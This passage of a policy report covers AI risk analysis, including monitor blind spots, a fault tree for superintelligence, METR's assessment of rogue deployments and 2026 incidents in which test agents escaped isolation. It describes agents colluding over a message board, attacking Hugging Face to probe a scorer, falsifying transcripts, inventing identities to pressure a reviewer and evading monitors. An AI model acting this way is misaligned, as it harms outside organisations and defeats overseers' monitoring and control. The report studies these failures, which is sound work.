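That is about one every 17 years, which many companies would accept. But suppose the company built the monitor on the same AI model as the agent. If the agent wrongly classifies a private server as public, the monitor may make the same error. Errors like this could raise the share of attempts that the monitor misses from 10% to 50%. Suppose use of the agent then grows eightfold.

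| Situation | Attempts a year | Attempts the monitor misses | Serious events a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 12 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Shared blind spots | 12 | 6 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Shared blind spots and eightfold use | 96 | 48 | 2.4 | 91% |

The last column assumes that serious events happen independently and at a steady rate. The company now expects one about every five months, 40 times the rate it first estimated, even though each run is no more likely than before to attempt something unauthorised and containment still stops 95% of the attempts that reach it. Shared failures and growth in use can therefore matter more than the original estimate. An analyst would learn more by asking which model the monitor uses than by refining the figure of one in 10,000.

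Both changes are realistic. Eightfold growth in use is modest compared with OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research computing power that runs AI for internal coding. On shared failures, Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their quantities as independent, and that this is "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others.

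Modelling the links between uncertain quantities properly is hard work, because five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45. One tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent the feedback loop at the centre of the singularity argument.

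The company can check for shared blind spots by comparing the monitor's logs with the containment logs. Containment should block about one attempt a year that the monitor missed if the original estimate is right, and nearly six if there are shared blind spots. Four or more such blocks would occur in only about 3% of years under the original estimate, but in 82% of years with shared blind spots.

### Where the numbers come from

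Tests can supply some of the numbers, but estimating the rate of a rare event takes many test runs. If the agent attempted nothing unauthorised in 1,000 runs, the true rate of unauthorised attempts could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the original calculation would give 1.8 serious events a year instead of 0.06. The company would need about 30,000 runs without an unauthorised attempt to support a figure of one in 10,000, and the test conditions would have to resemble real use.

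When tests and records are lacking, analysts ask experts for estimates. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a most likely value and a range. They then use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges, to show how far the total could vary. Because few people know both AI and a field such as cyber security well, Murray and colleagues have also tried using AI models as the experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, since the models providing the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed.

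A precise figure can hide how little anyone knows, so Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten. Using these bands would lose little in the worked example, because the three results would fall into different ones (0.01 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1, and 1 to 10 serious events a year).

### Deciding, and doing it again

The company also needs to know how bad a serious event would be. Suppose each event costs $5 million, and the company can buy a second monitor, built on a different model, for $1 million a year. The new monitor catches half of what the first one misses. Under the original estimate it would save $150,000 a year, so it isn't worth buying. With shared blind spots it would save $750,000, which is still too little. After use has grown eightfold it would save $6 million. The right decision could therefore change from one year to the next.

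Averages like these are a poor guide when the worst outcome is a catastrophe, and some industries set absolute limits instead. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For a single aircraft in constant flight, that is once in about 114,000 years. AI companies' thresholds, by contrast, mostly describe capabilities in words.

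Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cyber security, finance and submarine operations and found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Such guarantees are harder to give for AI because developers train a model instead of designing its internal logic, so they cannot prove how it will behave.

A company may present its decision as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case does not replace tracing the paths to harm, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and may never examine some of the ways it could fail. They recommend doing the risk analysis first and using its results as evidence in the safety case.

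The analysis also goes out of date. In the worked example, growth in use alone makes the result eight times as high. A company could decide in advance to repeat the analysis whenever use doubles, the agent gets a new permission, or engineers replace the model behind the agent or the monitor. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop feared that the field lacks the resources to keep up with new risks.

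### What capability tests add and leave out

AI companies put much of their effort into capability tests, which measure what a system can do, such as finding weaknesses in software. Touzet and colleagues argue that a test score is an input to a risk analysis, not its result. For the coding agent, a hacking test would help the company estimate how often containment fails. If the agent did badly even with expert help, the company would have good reason to lower its 5% estimate. Companies can also run capability tests before a system goes into use, when they have no logs to study.

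A test score doesn't measure exposure, which depends on how often a model is used and what it can access. Suppose one company runs a model 1,000 times a month on an isolated computer, and another runs the same model 80,000 times a month with access to the internet. The model's score is the same at both companies, but the risk is very different. The score also doesn't account for safeguards, including whether the monitor tends to miss the same problems the model does.

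Users matter most when the danger is deliberate misuse. To estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues need the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. A capability test mainly helps estimate the chance of success. But AI could also make attacks easy enough for many more people to try, and twice as many attackers would double the expected damage even if each one's chance of success stayed the same. Touzet and colleagues point out that treating every attempt as identical underestimates the risk, because someone whose first 100 fraudulent emails fail will write the next one differently.

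Analysts usually have to rely on judgement to turn a model's test score into a probability. Researchers have shown cyber security experts the hardest tasks that a model could solve and asked how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. This makes the judgement explicit, but the estimate still depends on it. The score may also be misleading, since some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

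### A fault tree for superintelligence

A company can check estimates about its coding agent against its logs, but nobody has any logs from a superintelligence. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, nevertheless used a fault tree to analyse the danger. Their top event is a global catastrophe caused by an AI that has improved itself until it far exceeds people in all respects. Six conditions must all hold for it to happen:

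1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
2. People build a "seed AI" that is able to start the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. People try to make the AI's goals safe and fail, or do not try.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The first three conditions allow the AI to overpower humanity, and the other three lead it to use that power to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assumed for their analysis that losing control to an AI would not in itself be a catastrophe. For readers who think it would be, the first three conditions are enough for a catastrophe.

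Each condition branches into more detailed ones. For example, containment might fail because the AI improves too quickly for people to intervene, or because it tricks the people guarding it. Barrett and Baum also marked where precautions could help, such as review boards for risky research. One of their routes to a seed AI is a "self-improvement specialist", an AI that is below human level in most respects but good at coding and AI research. This description is closer to what AI companies are now trying to build than to anything in 2016.

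The model contains no probabilities. Barrett and Baum treated each condition as true or false because many of the values were so uncertain that estimating them rigorously would have required much more research. In two places they did not know whether to join the conditions with AND or OR, so they wrote "AND/OR?". One of these places concerns four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during self-improvement, and anything else that might work. If any one of these measures is enough for safety, the AI is unsafe only when all four fail, but if all four are necessary, it is unsafe when any one fails.

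Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four measures has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that the AI is unsafe is then about 6% if one working measure is enough, and about 94% if all four must work. Better estimates for each measure would not remove this gap. Engineers can inspect how the coding agent's monitor and filter connect, but for a superintelligence the structure of the tree is unknown.

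The six conditions can share causes, just as the agent and its monitor can share blind spots. For example, a company racing a rival might neglect both containment and safe goals. If each condition had an independent 50% chance, all six would hold only 1.6% of the time, which may seem to support Shermer's objection to doomsday scenarios. Shared causes could make the true figure much higher, so the tree is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for calculating the risk.

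### METR's Frontier Risk Report

On 19 May 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published the Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of AI systems in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, including how they used those models. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This is a much smaller event than Barrett and Baum's catastrophe. METR studied the agents' abilities, their willingness to cause harm and the safeguards around them.

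METR judged the agents' ability using six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's computer systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. It also considered what the companies knew about the agents' everyday work. The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, they rebuilt complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which an agent would need to stay hidden.

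To judge willingness, METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had done to avoid detection. Faced with hard tasks, agents routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour, which makes this finding harder to dismiss as a product of contrived tests. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

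The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but it varied in quality and could fail against deliberate evasion.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

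The agents' inability to survive an investigation, which is the reassuring part of this conclusion, helps only if an investigation begins. An event tree would therefore place "somebody becomes suspicious" before "the company investigates". The conclusion also uses words such as "plausibly" where the worked example uses numbers. This is reasonable given the evidence, but it makes it hard to compare the danger with other risks or to decide how much a company should spend on reducing it.

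METR calls the report the "most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic risks from AI development so far, though in an update for its own supporters. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. But it depends on AI companies for access to their models, so a company could avoid this kind of scrutiny by refusing access.

METR argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. Regular assessments would cover internal systems and replace old findings before they become misleading. The report was published about two months after the period it covers. If time horizons were doubling every three months, they grew by more than half in that time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two months after the report appeared.

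## What does cyber security show about the warnings?

In *Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence* (2022), Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues at three British universities linked the singularity to the AI tools that protect computer networks. They predicted how attackers would use AI and why defences would fail, and proposed algorithms to keep systems running after a break-in. Their predictions can now be checked against tests and incidents from 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

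### A forecast from 2022

Radanliev and colleagues wrote that continued use of AI in defence and security "could eventually lead to a 'technological singularity' event". Citing Good, they called it seemingly inevitable, and said they wanted to reduce its probability rather than prevent it. Nothing can reduce the probability of an inevitable event, so the aim makes sense only if they meant delaying it or limiting the damage.

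For their literature review, Radanliev and colleagues searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar, once for the most cited work and once for recent articles in highly ranked journals. Their table of the state of the art lists five papers, all qualitative reviews. Five papers are a thin basis for judging a field, but the lack of quantitative work among them fits the complaint that follows, that analysts lack probabilities for cyber risk. According to Radanliev and colleagues, the data exist but there is no agreed way to collect them. They list sources that an organisation could combine, including external ones such as search engines for internet-connected devices, illegal online markets and collections of malicious software, and internal ones such as scans for weaknesses and records of the organisation's own machines. These data would help to answer Kaplan and Garrick's second question,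 how likely a failure is, but Radanliev and colleagues do not use the data to calculate any probability.

Six of the forecasts describe how AI will improve defence, for example by taking over routine monitoring to free scarce experts for other work. Several of these are about 2021, although the article appeared in June 2022. Another four describe attacks: AI that attacks defensive AI, poisoned training data, stolen training data, and false or missed alarms that disguise an attack. The last four give reasons why defences will fail. Academics test their tools on old data, while companies have fresh data but use old algorithms. Privacy rules restrict defenders but not criminals. Defenders seldom share their tools, while criminals sell theirs to one another. Small and medium-sized organisations can hardly afford AI defences.

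Radanliev and colleagues propose seven algorithms as a remedy. In order, these would predict automated attacks from public information, recognise polluted training data, anticipate how an attacker profiles a target, block that profiling, learn how attackers process data, pick out hostile bots, and sort large data sets. The fourth would also learn to write improved algorithms, a small case of the self-improvement that worries singularity theorists, though they do not discuss the danger. Their summary table lists only six algorithms and changes what some of the labels mean. In the table, the fourth algorithm checks whether an AI system can adapt after an attack has compromised it, which is the entry closest to the paper's purpose.

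Radanliev and colleagues start from the principle that no one can secure every system, so designers should plan for what happens after a defence fails. They add that the work never ends, because attackers adapt to each solution. With this approach, a company can replace a remote worry with questions it can answer about a system in use, such as who could alter its training data and which parts would still work after a break-in.

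Radanliev and colleagues propose the algorithms but report no trial of any of them. They support the framework by saying it complies with an Nvidia software toolkit and a think tank's report. Such compliance shows that the framework fits current practice but does not show that it stops attacks.

The paper's title also refers to super-forecasting, but the paper contains no forecasts of that kind. Superforecasters give probabilities that others can score afterwards, for example by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, so a 90% forecast of something that happens scores 0.01 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. Radanliev and colleagues give no probabilities, so their statement that attackers will poison training data would be equally correct after one case or a million.

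The most serious gap is between the forecasts and the singularity. For a fault in a security tool to lead to a singularity, an AI system would have to defeat the defence, gain computing power or influence, use what it gained for AI research, and make that research accelerate. The paper deals with the first step, then skips to a world that already contains superintelligences and suggests that people form coalitions with the like-minded ones.

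### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI models by having them attack simulated networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

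In May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer Mythos also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which The Decoder reports no other model had done. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck.

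The longer trend is better evidence. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. The first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 a year and the second by about 5.9. Two later models exceeded both trends.

These tests measure what a model can do to a vulnerable network when someone tells it to attack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI's caveat that it had explicitly directed the model and given it network access. AISI also says the results do not show how models would perform against defended company systems. For example, if defenders had a 5% chance of catching the attacker at each of the 32 steps, a 60% success rate would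 fall to about 12%. AISI is building harder simulations with active defences.

The ability to attack also spreads quickly. AISI found that a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that lag means the open model can handle tasks between about a third and just over half as long as those the best models can handle. A company that restricts its own model therefore gives defenders extra months rather than years. Defenders can use the same ability. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers use leading models to look for configuration errors in their own systems.

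### Hugging Face, July 2026

The Hugging Face incident began as a test of this kind. In ExploitGym, each agent must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test without the safeguards that protect its public products. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet, but some reached both through a shared internal service.

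METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Other agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

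METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

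OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. An analyst who had asked what a persistent agent does when it cannot succeed might have foreseen this hazard. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken task or stop safely.

The company had also treated each run as separate. If one agent in 10,000 discovers a way out and the company runs 20,000 isolated agents, about two get out, but if the agents share a message board, all its readers can. Sharing also weakened individual restraint. One agent noted that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the rest continued. Measuring how often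 a single agent misbehaves would not have revealed these group effects.

Another mistake was protecting tests less than products. OpenAI's monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, covered most of its internal coding agents but not these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It said this in an account published in late August, after it had studied the incident, so the monitors it had in July might have caught less.

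An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. Their repairs happened to erase the board, but agents built a new one after the tests resumed. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. In this case, the analysis failed after staff had the evidence, because nobody had decided who must act on it.

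Hugging Face, the victim, went public before OpenAI had connected its own agents with the attack. This makes it hard to believe that Hugging Face was staging a publicity stunt, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the AI developers of one. There are better reasons to be cautious about the published record. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for the details to be released so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

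### What Anthropic and AISI found in their own tests

OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began to review its own cyber tests and stopped running them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real systems in six of 141,006 runs, affecting three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration error had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed.

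The risk analysis had included isolation as a safeguard without any check that it existed. Anthropic admits that the test had seemed low-risk because all the targets inside it were fictional. The first two victims Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, so a count based on victims' complaints would have missed them. Random checks would probably have missed them too, since a sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six runs involved.

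Anthropic's first analysis was mistaken. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It also withdrew its July explanation that the incidents were closer to operational failures because the models had described the real internet as a simulation in their reasoning. When researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the record with stronger signs that the systems were real, it usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness.

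The July account described it as somewhat reassuring that the newest model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. In most reruns the model continued, so the stop may have been luck. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 itself took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this serious from its checks before release.

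AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, described in its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure its reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI does not yet know when, or to what extent, the agents treated the targets as real in their reasoning.

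This time AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure their full ability. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The incident began four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic had stopped its tests. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour, but it had no monitor designed to watch the test in real time.

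The rates also show that a figure from one setting is a poor guide to another. Anthropic's first review found about one break-in per 23,500 runs. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 overstepped its task in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. Part of the gap is because AISI counted failed attempts and Anthropic counted break-ins, but the tasks, models and internet access also differed.

### How the 2022 forecasts have fared

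Radanliev and colleagues' first forecast about attacks was that attackers would use AI against defensive AI, and this has partly come true. The Hugging Face agents spent days looking for ways to fool an automated scorer, and an agent in AISI's test planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to pick them up. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. The forecast was about hostile outsiders, but these agents belonged to the organisations testing them, and nobody had told them to attack real targets.

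It is still unclear whether the forecast of poisoned training data is right. The malicious code in AISI's incident could have contaminated software that other people use, but that is different from corrupting the data a defensive system learns from. OpenAI did find a fault that arose in training without any attacker, so a search for outside poisoners would have missed it. During one training run, its agents earned rewards for cheating in increasingly complex ways, which may have encouraged the later behaviour.

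Radanliev and colleagues expected attackers to study public data, or steal private data, to learn how defences work. The nearest case to stolen training data is the private evaluation data that OpenAI's agents copied from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The agents had also studied ExploitGym's published paper and code to learn how it scored them. Their method matches the one Radanliev and colleagues expected, although the agents were trying to beat a test rather than a defence.

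The warnings were most clearly right about disguised attacks. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. After someone publicly challenged the agent in AISI's test, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide evidence, so not every incident fits the warnings.

The forecast about small organisations is plausible but unconfirmed. Claude models got into the three organisations that Anthropic first identified by basic means such as weak passwords, and one model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found a way in. An attacker that can try so many targets with little effort will tend to find the least protected, and small organisations often have the least protection. But Anthropic does not say how large the affected organisations were, and one of the companies affected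 by the Mythos 5 incident was a security firm. A proper test would compare how often AI-assisted attacks succeed against small and large organisations.

The 2022 paper was less successful at explaining why defences fail, which it attributed to old data, old algorithms and a lack of sharing. In 2026 the main failures were monitors nobody had switched on for the tests, isolation nobody had verified, and a warning that did not reach the right people. The paper's advice to plan for failure has held up better. After its incident, AISI concluded that test designers should assume a capable model may exceed its task, and should limit in advance how far it could go.

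### Why the incidents are not signs of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion would require AI to speed up AI research, but the agents in these incidents were only trying to obtain flags or pass tests. The Hugging Face agents pooled the computing power of separate runs and gained access to a research cluster, but they used neither for AI research. These actions are examples of the early steps missing from Radanliev and colleagues' argument. The immediate effect was to slow AI progress, because OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run.

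Break-ins like these would be likely even without an explosion. Ordinary development has made models better at hacking and more persistent, and companies have then tested them with weak safeguards. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that an explosion has begun. Chan and colleagues use the Hugging Face incident to illustrate how people could lose control of AI. They base their case for an explosion on separate evidence about research productivity, which they say has not yet reached the necessary threshold.

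The incidents are stronger evidence for the claim that AI systems can pass on their faults. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only, and a model that behaves the same way might also cheat when checking its successor's training. None of the incidents shows this happening.

AISI's doubling times come closer to the evidence an explosion would produce, since they have shortened from eight months to 4.7 and two models have since beaten both trends. Yet larger training runs, more practice on cyber tasks or bigger budgets for each attempt could also speed up progress, and AISI says it is unclear whether the latest results mark a new trend. Researchers would have to show that AI's contribution to AI research caused the faster progress before counting it as evidence of an explosion.

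## What must companies and governments examine, and what is left out?

The companies doing AI research own the figures that could show whether AI is speeding it up. Their own safety policies and a handful of new laws determine whether anyone has to examine those figures. The policies deal directly with research automation, but each company interprets its own policy and can rewrite it. The laws are harder to change, but many of their duties begin only when a company releases a product.

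### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, sets a threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
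- AI capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate that Anthropic observed over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

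To recognise a doubling, Anthropic has to know the normal rate of progress, but published estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms range from threefold to tenfold. Combined with threefold growth in computing power, this means a normal year could bring a 9-fold to 30-fold gain. Since 30 is about 9 to the power of 1.5, the higher rate is about one and a half times the lower one. The uncertainty about the normal rate is therefore about half as large as the change Anthropic has to detect.

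The July version also settled a disputed case. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI did far more of the research but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. This could happen if the supply of chips grew more slowly and automated research offset the effect. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway growth. But faults can pass from one AI system to the next at any rate of progress, so a company whose staff no longer follow most of the research might still not cross the threshold.

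A separate part of the policy partly covers that danger by addressing AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their safety.

Anthropic has found its research threshold hard to apply. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective assessments than it liked. It then reworded the threshold in April and again in July. Anthropic deserves credit for explaining the changes, but outsiders will struggle to hold it to a threshold that changes so often.

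### When Anthropic would stop

Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop anything. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and strengthen its security. It recommends that any company at this level make a strong argument that neither foreign spies nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet this standard if its competitors do not.

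Its promises to delay depend on those competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold, and no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | To match their safety or do better, and delay until it does |
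| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind and careless | No specific promise to delay |

The last situation is the most dangerous of the four. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the policy does not cover. A participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that the earlier policy presented its commitments as unconditional and calls the change "massive". Anthropic's record of changes supports the objection, since it describes the 2024 version as keeping a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The argument about careless competitors may be right, but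 it applied equally when Anthropic made the original promise.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the greater risk. Anthropic commits to more for these internal systems than many companies do for their products, but it decides which models qualify.

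The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see an almost complete version of the report and publish their criticisms, but they cannot stop a model.

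### OpenAI's critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High and Critical levels of capability. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have reduced the risks enough. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also work during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model, so this level matters most for internal systems.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, quotes OpenAI's definition of the Critical level for self-improvement. A model reaches this level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for example to four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. In four months at that pace, OpenAI would complete about four generations, which would have taken more than a year and a half at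 the 2024 pace. By the time OpenAI could confirm that the faster pace had lasted, much of what the threshold is meant to prevent might already have happened.

The critique calls the threshold too permissive and proposes a halt once METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading conference. An independent body could not yet apply this rule, even though it sounds more precise than the threshold. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, far beyond METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement.

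*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* is stronger in its objection to self-assessment. It lists outside organisations that test OpenAI's models for biological and cyber risks, including US and British government institutes, but finds none that test for self-improvement. OpenAI therefore judges its own progress on the one capability that could set off an intelligence explosion.

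In cyber security, a Critical threshold has already come within reach. OpenAI promised in its framework to "halt further development" at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. After the Hugging Face break-in, experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have passed the threshold. In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Later that month it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

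Rewriting the document was reasonable because most of it dated from 2023, when these levels were hypothetical. The policy also had some practical effect. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI linked the possible threshold and the break-in to its work on stronger safeguards at every stage of training, and it delayed its largest planned training run. But OpenAI was free to change the rule it had to obey as soon as that rule began to matter.

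In September OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a large training run continues. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries and normally concern deployment in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A model still in training has no final form and perhaps no settled use, so its safety case would have to cover abilities it might gain before the next check. The proposal would still require an examination while the company can stop before the model does any work, but its value would depend on who could reject the safety case.

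### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay affects job applicants more than it affects the oversight of AI research, which falls mainly under the duties for general-purpose models.

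In the United States, California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how these four sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, treat systems that a company uses only internally.

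| Rules | Do they reach internal use? | What officials receive | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Probably, but nobody has tested the wording | A general description of safety procedures, and reports of serious incidents | The company judges which changes require a new assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the use is "extensive" | Confidential summaries every quarter, and incident reports within 15 days | A register of developers, and a way to check the summaries |
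| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, if the use is "extensive" | Confidential summaries every quarter, and incident reports within 72 hours | Protection for whistleblowers, and a way to check the summaries |
| Federal bill | Developers must cooperate, but the ban on non-compliant deployment covers only outside release | Code, training data and models, on request | A way to find out whom to ask |

In September 2026 six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company could break this public promise without breaking the law.

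### Why internal systems slip through

Product law usually assumes that a company develops a product and then releases it, and that the danger begins with the release. AI research agents don't fit this sequence, because an agent may start as an experiment, take on more work each week and become essential without anyone deciding to deploy it.

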